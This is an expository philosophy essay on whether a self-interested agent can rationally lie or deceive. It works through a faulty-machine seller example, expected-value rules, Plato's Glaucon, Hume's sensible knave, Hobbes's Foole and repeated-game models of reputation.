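# Can it be rational for a self-interested agent to deceive?

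## What the question asks

Moral philosophy, decision theory and game theory all ask whether a self-interested agent can have good reason to deceive. A self-interested agent is one whose only ultimate aim is that its own life go as well as possible. The question is whether such an agent would ever do well to assert something it does not believe, and whether holding consistently to its principles rules out such assertions or sometimes requires them. Philosophers have given contradictory answers, partly because they disagree about what reason demands and partly because they mean different things by "interest", "lie" and "consistent".

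A seller who knows that a machine is faulty makes a profit of 100 by calling it sound, if the buyer believes the claim, and 20 by admitting the fault. The lie therefore appears to be worth 80. But the example doesn't specify what happens if the buyer doubts the claim, or discovers the fault a week later and tells the whole town, and much of the disagreement is about what to assume in those cases.

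### Self-interest and advantage

A self-interested agent, or egoist, can still be pleasant and helpful. It can keep promises and do favours for its neighbours, so long as it does these things for its own benefit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes three doctrines. Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Ethical egoism is the claim that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises their self-interest. Rational egoism applies the same condition to what a person has reason to do.

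The question about the seller belongs to rational egoism, so it does not matter much here that psychological egoism looks false. The psychologist Daniel Batson found that people who felt strong empathy for someone in need helped no less when they believed nobody would know whether they had helped. That is evidence about what motivates actual people. One can still ask what someone who cared only about their own life would have reason to do, without first settling whether the lie is morally wrong.

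"Self-interest" must exclude some desires, though. If it covered whatever a person most wants, a seller who admits the fault purely for the buyer's sake would be acting from self-interest, just like one who lies for the money, and the question would have no content. The usual solution is to count only self-regarding desires, such as a desire for one's own pleasure, although philosophers dispute exactly where to draw the line.

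The remaining question is what makes a life go well, since profit is only a stand-in for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, and the seller's gains and losses can differ under each.

For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The extra 80 is worth having if the pleasure it brings outweighs the guilt and worry the lie causes, and a seller with no conscience and no fear of discovery would feel neither. On a desire theory, well-being is getting what one wants, which is different from feeling that one has got it. A seller might want to be a dealer whom people are right to trust, as well as to have the money. Even an undiscovered lie would defeat that first desire, whether or not it troubled the seller.

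Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is a well-known test of whether such unfelt losses count. The imagined device would give a person whatever experiences they most valued for the rest of their life, without their knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in. Anyone who refuses for their own well-being, and not out of duty to others, should at least be open to the idea that a lie can harm the liar in a way the liar never feels. Hedonists can reply that the intuition against the machine is unreliable, so the test does not settle the matter.

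Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and that their value isn't reducible to pleasure or satisfied desire. Virtue may be one of these things. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle each argued, in somewhat different ways, that virtue is part of a person's own well-being, and Aristotle thought that the virtuous choice is always in the interest of the one who makes it. On his view, if honesty is a virtue, the lying seller has miscalculated, because lying means giving up something worth more than 80.

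Counting honesty as part of a person's welfare nearly settles the question in advance, and it relies entirely on a contestable theory of well-being. Suppose that everything a person wants favours ignoring other people's troubles, and that none of these wants rests on a factual mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, it is implausible and objectionably paternalistic to insist that this person's welfare "really" lies in helping. An honest seller may also be a finer human being without being better off. The more interesting arguments would have to persuade even a seller who cares only about, say, comfort and money.

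### Asserting, lying and deceiving

Accounts of assertion agree that to assert something is to claim that it is the case, but they differ on what claiming consists in. One suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces to the philosophers Max Black and Donald Davidson, is that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. This would explain why it is odd to say "The machine is sound, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true at once. (Philosophers call sentences of this kind Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.) It also helps to explain why assertions are useful to a dishonest seller. The buyer gets both a claim about the machine and a sign that the seller, who knows the machine, believes the claim.

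An assertion is insincere when the speaker presents it as their belief but does not believe it. Marsili stresses in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the assertion is true. If a seller misreads a gauge and concludes that a good machine is faulty, calling it sound is still insincere.

Insincerity also comes in degrees. A seller who is sure of the fault is a clearer case than one who thinks a fault slightly more likely than not. Marsili puts the boundary roughly where the speaker becomes more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Another seller might never have inspected the machine and have no view about it, but call it sound because that is what one says to customers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls this sort of talk "bullshit", and Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*,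 treat it as a separate category from lies, half-truths and withholding information. It is insincere in the sense just given, but whether it is lying is disputed.

Lying has no universally accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The traditional definition requires a statement that the speaker believes false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The intention requirement is a problem, as an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson shows. A student who has cheated in an examination tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean will not believe him and does not intend him to, but the dean punishes only students who confess, so the student escapes punishment by denying it.

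Most people would say the student lied, and Marsili reports growing agreement among philosophers that lying does not require an intention to deceive. Some disagree, arguing that when both parties know the statement is false, the speaker is not really vouching for it and so is not lying.

It helps to separate a lie from its effect when asking about strategy, as the economist Joel Sobel does in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). He calls a statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false, given the accepted meaning of the words, whether or not it misleads anyone. Sobel accepts that this definition makes most ironic remarks lies. He defines deception as deliberately leading someone to less accurate beliefs, whether by a lie, a true statement or an action. He also defines both ideas formally for use in game theory.

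Deceiving differs from lying, since a lie can fail to deceive anyone and a person can deceive by telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying gives an example from two linguists. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with Valentino the night before.

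This is called paltering. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from both stating a falsehood and keeping quiet. They illustrate those two with an example close to the case of the machine, in which someone selling a car with a faulty transmission can claim that the transmission works well or fail to mention the fault. A palterer would do something in between, such as remarking that the car started first time on every cold morning last winter. A seller could also palter without words, perhaps by painting over the crack.

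Whether an egoist can gain by lying and whether he can gain by deceiving are separate questions, and an argument that settles one may leave the other open. The seller's 100 depends on the buyer's belief, and a lie is only one way to produce that belief. If a true remark about cold mornings would produce it just as well, a self-interested seller has no reason so far to prefer the lie, and may have some reason to avoid it, since the true remark will be easier to defend afterwards. The student, however, gains from a false statement that nobody believes.

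### What "consistent with its principles" can mean

People who say that a consistent egoist must lie, or cannot lie, may have any of three demands in mind.

One of them is consistency over time, which means acting at each moment as one's principle and earlier plans require. Rational egoism already includes part of this, because it holds that when a benefit arrives does not matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism illustrates this with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose someone does not care now about having a pension but will want one later, and their life as a whole will go better with it. According to rational egoism, this person should start paying in. The rival "present-aim" theory does not imply this, because it holds that one has most reason to satisfy the desires one has now. An egoist seller therefore cannot ignore the customers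 that a lie will lose next year merely because next year seems far away.

It is harder to tell what consistency requires when the agent has a plan. Suppose that last winter the seller resolved, out of self-interest, to admit every fault, because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. Today's buyer is a tourist who will leave tomorrow and never come back. Keeping the resolution means admitting the fault, but the egoist principle, applied afresh to today's facts, seems to favor hiding it. Which choice is consistent depends on whether the principle governs single acts or whole plans, and egoists disagree about that.

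A different demand is that everyone could follow the principle. Egoism easily meets a weak version of this demand, since it prescribes the same thing to everyone in a relevantly similar situation, so the seller's competitors should look after themselves just as the seller should. A stricter version requires that the principle would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted on it, which is harder for the seller to satisfy. If every owner of a faulty machine calls it sound, and buyers know this, then buyers can't learn from the word "sound" whether a machine works, and calling a machine sound no longer earns anyone the extra 80.

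The remaining demand is publicity, that one could state the principle openly. The seller can hardly tell the buyer, "I describe machines as sound whenever it pays me to." An egoist generally has reason not to recommend egoism to others or justify its conduct to them in egoist terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry grants that this may disqualify egoism as a moral theory but denies that it shows any inconsistency, since a player can think an opponent would be wise to adopt a certain strategy and still hope that the opponent does not. The philosopher Brian Medlin, by contrast, argued on grounds of this kind that egoism is inconsistent.

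These demands are separate tests, although the policy of lying whenever it pays seems to fail both of the last two. A seller whose rule is to charge less than every competitor can advertise that rule and keep to it for thirty years, but two sellers in the same town cannot both follow it. Every seller could follow a rule of very occasionally passing off a faulty machine as sound, and buyers would still do well to trust sellers most of the time. But a seller who announced that rule would lose customers to competitors who had the same rule and kept quiet. A third seller sincerely declares that one should always admit faults, but drops the rule as soon as there is 80 to be made. Anyone could announce that principle and everyone could follow it, but this seller has failed to keep to it.

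### Four answers

One view is that the seller should lie or tell the truth depending on which is better for the seller, counting all the consequences.

Others share the egoist's aim but hold that honesty serves it, because people stop dealing with those who cheat them. On this view, a prudent seller will routinely behave honestly.

A more ambitious position is that the seller does best to become someone who can be sincere, because behaving honestly for gain is not enough. Such a seller would therefore admit the fault even when lying would bring in more.

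And some philosophers, Spinoza and Kant among them, hold that reason never advises deceit at all, whatever the seller stands to gain by it.

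## The case for lying whenever it pays

A self-interested seller chooses prices, opening hours and suppliers by their results. Defenders of selective lying think the seller should choose words the same way. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why words are different, and can't appeal to the wrongness of lying, because the question is only what serves the seller. The defenders think no such explanation exists. To them, saying that a machine is in good condition is an action like repainting it or moving it to the front of the shop, and the truth of the statement matters to the seller only through its consequences.

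A seller who lies often has a lot to lose, since buyers who rely on a false statement tend to come back angry. But sometimes a liar has almost nothing to lose. Suppose a traveller tells a gang of robbers that his purse holds all his money, although there is more in the lining of his coat. If they believe him, he keeps the rest, and he has no future business with them to protect. Few people would call this lie irrational. Although it differs morally from the seller's lie, an egoist would compare the two only by their odds and stakes.

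### A rule for a single lie

Suppose that a lie earns nothing if the buyer doubts it. Let *b* be the chance that the buyer believes it, *G* the gain in that case, *d* the chance that someone finds out, *L* the loss that follows discovery, and *T* what the truth would bring. The seller should then lie if

*b* × *G* − *d* × *L* > *T*

For the faulty machine, *G* is 100 and *T* is 20, so lying at first seemed to bring 80 more than telling the truth. Suppose the buyer believes the lie with a chance of 0.8, and there is a 0.1 chance of a discovery that costs the seller 500 in lost trade. Lying then brings 80 − 50 = 30 on average, which is only 10 more than telling the truth. If the chance of discovery is 0.15, lying brings 80 − 75 = 5, and the seller should admit the fault. The two options break even when the chance of discovery is 0.12.

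Lying is rational only if it pays better than every alternative, including paltering, which means misleading someone with a true remark. Paltering might convince the buyer only 70 per cent of the time, but it might cost the seller 300 instead of 500 if discovered, because a true remark is easier to defend. With the same 0.1 chance of discovery, its expected gain would be 40, so the seller should palter rather than lie.

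This is how economists usually treat choices under risk. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) applies the same reasoning to lawbreaking, including fraud and tax evasion. On his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Likewise, two sellers may want the same things, but one is honest because a competitor inspects every machine the shop sells.

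Becker writes of utility rather than money, and the difference can change the answer. Losing 500 would hurt a seller with savings of only 600 much more than a rich one. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption on which extra money is worth less the more one has, this seller should tell the truth at the original odds, even though the lie still brings more money on average.

### Glaucon's challenge

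Under the rule, the main reason to be honest is the loss that comes from being caught. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, the brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus ask Socrates what would happen to a person who had no such loss to fear. They want him to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. Justice here covers much more than honest speech, but deception is central to their challenge.

Glaucon begins with what he says is the common view of why people have rules. On this view, it is best to wrong others and get away with it, and worst to suffer wrongs without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot secure the best, so they settle for an agreement not to wrong one another. Anyone strong enough to do without the agreement would be mad to join it.

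To support this, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave the same way.

Glaucon's ring makes its wearer invisible, which reduces the chance of discovery to zero and leaves everything else as it was. If someone's reasons for honesty all disappear when they put it on, they were reasons to avoid getting caught. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Glaucon only predicts that a just man and an unjust man would act the same way with the ring, and even if everyone would do the same, they might all be making a mistake. The argument also has little to do with lying, since an invisible thief doesn't need to tell anyone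 anything.

Glaucon's other comparison fills both gaps. He imagines a perfectly unjust man with the greatest reputation for justice, and a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. The just man is tortured and executed, while the unjust man holds office, marries as he likes and does well in business. Socrates must judge which of them is happier, so the question is explicitly about whose life goes better. The unjust man also has to deceive his neighbours continually, because he lives in full view of them, and he must be able to "speak with effect" if any of his crimes come to light.

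This comparison separates being honest from seeming honest. Customers come to a seller because they think the seller is honest, and they would come just the same if they were wrong. Adeimantus observes that parents tell their children to be just for the sake of the reputation it brings, and a clever child will realise that they are recommending the reputation, not justice itself. When someone objects that wickedness is hard to hide, his imaginary youth answers that "Nothing great is easy" and that secret clubs and teachers of rhetoric can help.

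Neither brother accepts the view he defends, and Plato spends much of the dialogue replying that injustice ruins the unjust person's soul. Glaucon's comparison is also lopsided as a guide to action. A real seller can usually be honest and be known to be honest, so the tortured just man is not the relevant alternative. But the comparison does show that praising honesty for its rewards gives an egoist no reason to be honest when appearing honest would earn the same rewards.

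### Hume's sensible knave

Magic rings and flawless reputations are a lot to assume. The philosopher David Hume needs neither in the last section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He has been arguing that virtue serves the interest of the virtuous person, and the one possible exception he allows is justice, by which he mainly means respecting property and keeping faith. A "sensible knave", he says, may think that a particular act of dishonesty will add considerably to his fortune without doing much harm to society. Such a man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". (Thomas Hobbes had argued a century earlier with a similar character, the "Foole", who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement.)

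Hume's example separates the value of a single honest act from the value of the general practice of honesty. The seller gains a great deal from living in a town where people mostly tell the truth about machines. It doesn't follow that admitting this fault to this tourist helps to keep the practice going. The philosopher Charles Pigden points out in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that the knave does not even set a bad example, because nobody knows what he has done.

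Hume admits that it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy a man who thinks the knave's reasoning needs one. Instead he describes what the knave gives up for "worthless toys and gewgaws", above all peace of mind and the ability to look back on his own conduct with satisfaction. Pigden notes that this works only on people who already care about such things. Hume's claim that "ingenuous natures" dislike treachery too much to be swayed by profit is nearly a tautology, since it describes people who already value honesty above money.

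Many sellers probably do have some of these feelings. *Why Lies Don't Pay* (2023), an article in the *Rutgers Business Review*, reports that dishonesty brought people more guilt than happiness, even those with low-to-average moral character, and that larger financial rewards made the guilt worse. Such guilt is a lying cost, a loss that the speaker bears for saying something false, apart from the lie's effect on the listener. The rule can subtract this cost too. Since the seller's lie beats the truth by only 10, a seller who would pay more than 10 to be free of the guilt should admit the fault. If the guilt grows with the reward, a bigger profit may not make the lie worthwhile. But the knave feels no reluctance at all, so evidence about people with weak consciences does not show that the knave would feel guilty.

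Pigden argues that such a knave need not be irrational. Hume held that beliefs reached by reasoning cannot move people to act unless they serve a desire or disposition those people already have. The knave can therefore know every relevant fact about his fraud, including that it is wrong, and remain unmoved. Even if rationality is defined to include concern for one's own long-term good, he need not be irrational, because the fraud serves that concern.

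Several of Hume's contemporaries thought this consequence discredited his whole system. George Gleig, in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, imagined a knave who secretly takes money from a worthless miser's hoard, hurts nobody, and perhaps gives some of it to the poor. Gleig believed that only religion gave the knave a sufficient motive not to steal. Pigden replies that such arguments either assume that knavery is irrational, which is the point in dispute, or show only that it would be bad if knavery were rational.

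Divine punishment also would not change how the knave reasons. If he believed that discovery was certain and the loss enormous, the same calculation that now makes him dishonest would make him honest. Adeimantus also considers divine punishment, and says that perhaps there are no gods, or they do not care about human affairs, and that the poets who tell us about them also say that sacrifices can win them over.

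### Whether the liar is inconsistent

The knave's principle is to do whatever makes his own life go best, and it includes no commitment to the truth. If he tells one customer the truth in the morning and lies to another in the afternoon, he has applied the same principle to different facts. When he knows that a lie will bring him 30 and the truth 20, telling the truth would be inconsistent with his principle.

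The seller can lie without holding contradictory beliefs. He believes that the machine is unsound, and he presents himself as believing that it is sound as a means to his aim.

The knave also relies on other people being more honest than he is, and he could hardly tell them so. But rational egoism does not require a principle that everyone could follow or that its holder could state openly. His estimate of 500 already accounts for the customers he would lose next year. A critic who calls him inconsistent has to show that rationality requires something more of people, whatever their aims.

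It is also not obvious that an egoist would gain by giving up his egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism considers an egoist who needs other people's cooperation and therefore acts as if their interests mattered. If he does this for long enough, others will think he is sincere, and in many situations they can't see his real motive or don't care about it. Giving up egoism could commit him to sacrifices that bring him nothing in return. The entry concludes that it is safer, and apparently feasible, to remain an egoist while cooperating in most cases.

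### Lies that paid

Philosophers can simply stipulate that a knave succeeds, but Bhide and Stevenson (1990) looked at real business dealings in *Why Be Honest If Honesty Doesn't Pay*. They hoped to find that honesty was the best policy. After their interviews they concluded that treachery can pay and that punishment for it is "neither swift nor sure".

Their clearest case is Philippe Kahn, whose software company, Borland, needed a full-page advertisement in *BYTE* magazine in 1983 but had no money for it. Before the magazine's salesman arrived, Kahn hired extra people to look busy and prepared a sham advertising plan with *BYTE* crossed out. He told the salesman that the magazine had the wrong readers and that the company couldn't afford it. The salesman pleaded and offered credit. Kahn had expected to sell perhaps $20,000 worth of software but sold $150,000.

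Kahn's remark about the readers was a lie, because *BYTE* was the one magazine he wanted. He also used the chart to deceive the salesman without words, but the statement that Borland could not afford the advertisement was true. In terms of the rule, Kahn had little to lose. He said he would have had nowhere else to go if the advertisement had failed, so he may not have had much of a business to damage.

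Bhide and Stevenson give several reasons why punishment fails. Suppliers who need a department store's orders put up with its broken promises. Pigden finds a similar pattern in Jane Austen's novels, where a knave who treats equals and superiors decently can often exploit inferiors without losing any esteem he cares about. Bhide and Stevenson add that retaliation takes time the victim could spend on new business, and that victims often cannot tell whether the other party acted in bad faith, was incompetent or had bad luck.

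That last difficulty lets a well-informed seller get away with an occasional lie. A seller who knows machines well and lies once a year may mislead customers less often than an honest seller who keeps misreading the gauge. Customers who judge sellers by how often their statements are right would then have good reason to stay with the liar.

These cases show that lying can benefit the liar, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because people whose bluffs failed are less likely to describe them to a magazine. Bhide and Stevenson also warn against judging a decision by its outcome. Exxon's lack of promised clean-up equipment proved very expensive after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but they ask whether skimping on it was a bad business decision when a spill seemed so unlikely. Likewise, Kahn's success does not prove that his bluff was a good bet. Bhide and Stevenson conclude that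 most business people keep their word anyway, because they want to.

### Misjudging the odds

The seller has to guess the numbers in the rule, and a small error can reverse the answer. A seller who puts the chance of discovery at 0.10 when it is really 0.15 expects to make 30 from each lie but makes only 5 on average, less than the 20 given up by lying. Experience may not correct the mistake quickly. If the seller tells twenty such lies, there is about a 40 per cent chance that buyers will expose no more than the two the seller expected.

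Even guesses that are right on average do not help the seller much. Suppose that the true chance of discovery is always 0.13, slightly too high for lying to be profitable, and that the seller guesses too high as often as too low. The seller tells the truth whenever the guess is above 0.12 and lies whenever it is below, and so lies only when underestimating the risk. More generally, someone who tells only the lies that look profitable tends to lie in the cases where they have been too optimistic.

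Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a framework from theoretical economics to describe how an error of this kind can become permanent. An agent acts on its beliefs, its actions produce the evidence it sees, and it adopts whichever available belief best fits that evidence. If none of the available beliefs is accurate, the agent can settle into deceiving through steps that are each reasonable given the one before, however large the real penalties are. A seller who assumes that buyers always complain when they discover a fault will count silent buyers as satisfied, even if they are warning their friends.

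The penalty may also come years later. One of Bhide and Stevenson's interviewees described an investment bank that habitually changed the terms of a deal just before closing. Clients put up with this while they had no other source of finance, and left as soon as they had a choice. Until then, the bank's managers could have checked their accounts and found no sign that the practice was costing them anything.

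Hume adds that knaves plan to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. The rule makes it easy to give in, because the seller considers each sale as a possible exception, and the person estimating the risk is the one who wants the money. The risk of exposure also accumulates with each lie. If each lie has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, someone who tells ten has about a 65 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. If a single exposure ends all future trust, 500 is probably far too low an estimate of the loss for a seller with a thriving business.

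Pigden answers that the downfall of overconfident knaves does not show that cautious knavery fails. The seller can allow for all these errors, perhaps by lying only when the lie appears to beat the truth by 40 or more, and never to anyone who lives in the town. That would still be a policy of lying when it pays. But one day a lie to a local buyer will seem to beat the truth by 30, and the seller will feel quite sure of the figures. Following the policy then means choosing what looks like the worse act. Whether that is rational depends on whether one should assess each act separately, as Derek Parfit did, or assess the policy behind it.

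## The case that honesty pays

Many philosophers who accept the egoist's aim still advise the seller to admit the fault. Some argue that a good reputation earns the seller more than a lie would. Others argue that deceiving people harms the deceiver even if nobody finds out.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave the argument from reputation its classic form in Chapter XV of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government live in a state of war, and that reason shows them rules, or "laws of nature", that lead out of it. The third law is to keep one's covenants, which are agreements that at least one side has yet to fulfill.

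Hobbes's imaginary opponent, the Foole, claims that there is no such thing as justice. He argues that each person has to look after their own survival and contentment, so it cannot be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits them. He has large prizes in mind, such as a kingdom. On his view, an heir who could gain one by killing his father, and whom no one could then punish, would have no reason to hold back.

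Hobbes limits the dispute to cases where someone has already received what the other side promised, or is sure to receive it. For example, a seller might have taken payment in advance for a sound machine and now have only a faulty one to send. He excludes cases where neither side has done its part and no authority can make them. Hobbes argues that neither side can then rely on the other, and their promises are not covenants.

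Hobbes replies that a decision should be judged by what the agent could reasonably expect. If someone had every reason to expect that an act would ruin him, a lucky accident does not make the act wise, so examples of traitors who prospered do not show that treachery is rational. He then argues that in a state of war nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. Allies who understood their own interests would never knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. If they take him in, or let him stay, they are making a mistake, and no one can reasonably rely on other people's mistakes to keep him alive. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and that if he does win one, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

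The step about mistakes is the weak one, because people count on each other's mistakes all the time. The rule for a single lie already accounts for this with *b*, the chance that the buyer believes it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, quoted in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson 2015), objected that breaking a covenant accords with reason if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain is large enough.

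Hobbes's answer works better in the setting he had in mind, where losing one's allies probably means death. If that loss is as bad as losing 50,000, a gain of 80 is worth the risk only when the chance of exposure is below 0.16 per cent. Few people could estimate such a small chance with confidence. A dealer in a peaceful country has much less to fear and can move to another town.

### The Foole who keeps quiet

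Hobbes writes that a man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may reasonably do so, but a seller who successfully hides a fault makes no such declaration.

Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, summarises an interpretation that Kinch Hoekstra built on this point. Hoekstra distinguishes a Silent Foole, who keeps his opinion to himself, an Explicit Foole, who says it aloud, and a Flagrant Foole, who breaks his word so openly that he might as well have said it. On this reading, Hobbes is answering those who make their opinion public, and his case is easy to make because they destroy themselves in the name of their own advantage. But the answer then no longer applies to Hume's knave, who would never announce his policy.

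Peter Hayes replied to Hoekstra that the silent Foole is the only one worth arguing against. Robson agrees, because any argument that a secretive Foole is irrational applies even more strongly to an open one. Springborg objects to Hoekstra on textual grounds. Hobbes's sentence paraphrases a Psalm and describes a fool who speaks "in his heart" and only "sometimes also with his tongue". The Latin *Leviathan* calls him *insipiens*, which Springborg takes to mean a madman, not a loudmouth.

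The philosopher Stephen Darwall's lecture notes, *Hobbes IV* (2008), set out two possibilities for how Hobbes might answer the quiet one. Hobbes may mean that breaking a covenant sometimes turns out well but never has the best expected result, given what a person can know at the time. Kavka's objection applies directly to this claim, because it is a claim about odds.

On the other reading, which is Kavka's own, a person facing very high stakes and poor evidence may do better to follow a rule, such as "keep covenants unless doing so threatens my life", than to trust their own judgement each time. Darwall compares the situation to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has many chambers. Each pull of the trigger can look like a good bet, but someone who keeps taking such bets will eventually die.

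Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads the passage as an unfinished argument that it can be prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. The seller could sign a guarantee that pays any buyer of a faulty machine three times the price. This kind of binding poses no difficulty for egoists, because once the guarantee is in force, admitting the fault is in the seller's interest. A private resolution with no penalty is more difficult for them, since the seller can drop it when the tourist walks in.

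None of these readings has won general agreement. *Reason and Justice* (2023) attributes this to an unresolved tension in Hobbes's theory between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable. Roughly, a rational person pursues their own ends effectively, while a reasonable person is willing to abide by fair terms that others also accept. The Foole claims only that breaking covenants can be rational, so showing that he is unreasonable would not refute him.

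### How much future trade outweighs a lie

Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, interprets Hobbes's reply using folk theorems, a family of results in game theory. When people deal with each other repeatedly and do not know which dealing will be the last, keeping agreements can be an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. This works if everyone keeps agreements with people who have never cheated, refuses to keep them with people who have, and cares enough about future dealings.

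Suppose honest trade earns the seller 20 in every period, and a lie earns an extra 80 once. For simplicity, suppose also that buyers always believe the lie at first, detect it before the next period with probability *d*, and never trade with the seller again if they detect it.

The answer depends on the discount factor *D*, which is the weight the seller gives to the next period compared with this one. If *D* is 0.9, then 20 in the next period counts as 18 now, and 20 in the period after that counts as 16.2. This need not mean that the seller is impatient. Vanderschraaf defines the discount factor as the probability that there will be another round, and even an egoist who cares equally about every part of their life has to allow for the chance that the business closes. The future trade at stake is worth

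20 × (*D* + *D*² + *D*³ + …) = 20 × *D*/(1 − *D*)

and a lie puts it at risk with a chance of *d*. So honesty pays if

80 ≤ *d* × 20 × *D*/(1 − *D*)

If *D* is the chance of another round, the seller can expect *D*/(1 − *D*) further rounds on average. The extra 80 from deceiving equals the gain from four rounds of honest trade. For honesty to pay, the seller must therefore expect at least four more rounds if detection is certain, and proportionately more if it is less likely.

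| Chance of detection (*d*) | Lowest *D* at which honesty pays | Expected further periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 400 |

A seller who plans to lie at every sale until somebody notices faces the same thresholds as one who plans to lie once. Under these assumptions, if a single lie is worth telling today, another will be worth telling at every later sale.

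The length of a period matters a great deal. If the seller sells a machine every week, a *D* of 0.976 means only about a 28 per cent chance that the business survives the year. A seller of one machine a year would need to be almost 98 per cent sure of still trading next year. Frequent dealings can therefore make honesty pay even in a business with poor prospects. (The loss of 500 assumed earlier for a single lie corresponds to a *D* of about 0.96.)

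These figures assume that buyers punish liars and only liars. Vanderschraaf, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, points out that repeated dealings have many other equilibria. In one, nobody keeps any agreement, and honesty earns nothing. Buyers might also trust everyone unconditionally, which would leave the seller free to cheat them. The theorem shows that honesty can be rational for an egoist, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it must be.

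Permanent punishment also works badly in a town where people make honest mistakes, because eventually everyone would have a bad record and all trade would stop. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a more forgiving strategy, under which an offender can regain good standing by keeping agreements for a certain number of rounds while others need not keep theirs. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent. If buyers return after a boycott of four periods, the seller loses at most 80, which is too little to deter the lie even if detection is certain. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the boycott would have to last more than forty periods.

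Mistaken punishment weakens the case further. Suppose buyers abandon a lying seller 10 per cent of the time but also abandon an honest one 4 per cent of the time, perhaps because they mistake a misread gauge for a lie. Lying then raises the seller's risk of being abandoned by only 6 percentage points. An honest seller who faces the 4 per cent risk can expect at most 500 of future trade, so the lie costs at most 30, and honesty doesn't pay in this case for any value of *D*.

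Buyers also have to learn who lied, usually from one another. In a computer model that Vanderschraaf describes, agents swapped blacklists of known cheats when they met, and those who kept agreements with everyone not blacklisted did better over time than the cheats. But all the lists were assumed to be accurate. When Vanderschraaf let the cheats add their innocent victims to the lists, the cheats did better than the honest agents, because honest agents began to punish the wrong people. A dishonest seller can do the same by telling the town that the buyer broke the machine. Credit bureaus and similar institutions help by keeping records that everyone knows to be reliable, so the case for honesty is stronger in places that have them.

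### The last sale and the big sale

Suppose everyone knows that the seller will retire after the tenth sale. At the tenth sale, a self-interested seller has no later trade to lose and so will lie, and buyers who realise this will not take the seller's word. Honesty at the ninth sale therefore cannot protect the trade at the tenth, so the seller should lie at the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale.

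Vanderschraaf finds the basic idea of what game theorists call backward induction in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help tomorrow from a neighbour whose own corn is already in, so he refuses to help today, and both lose their harvests.

The argument works even if nobody knows exactly when the last dealing will be. Kavka and Skyrms observed that an upper limit on the number of dealings is enough, and it's safe to say that nobody will live to make a million agreements. But everyone must know the limit, know that the others know it, and follow the reasoning through every step. Trust can survive if people are less sure of what others know.

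Honesty can also survive a known end to trade if buyers are slightly unsure of the seller's motives. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that in games with a known end, a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can make reputations worth building. Buyers might think, for example, that there's a small chance the seller cannot bear to lie. A purely self-interested seller then has a reason to admit faults, because one exposed lie would end that belief. But as retirement approaches, the seller has less future trade to protect, and at some point lying becomes worthwhile.

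In *A Theory of Credibility*, Joel Sobel (1985) models how someone with unknown motives becomes credible. A person must decide whether to trust an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. The enemy gains by misleading her, but if he lies too early she will stop listening. He therefore gives her accurate and useful information about small matters and lies only when a large one comes along.

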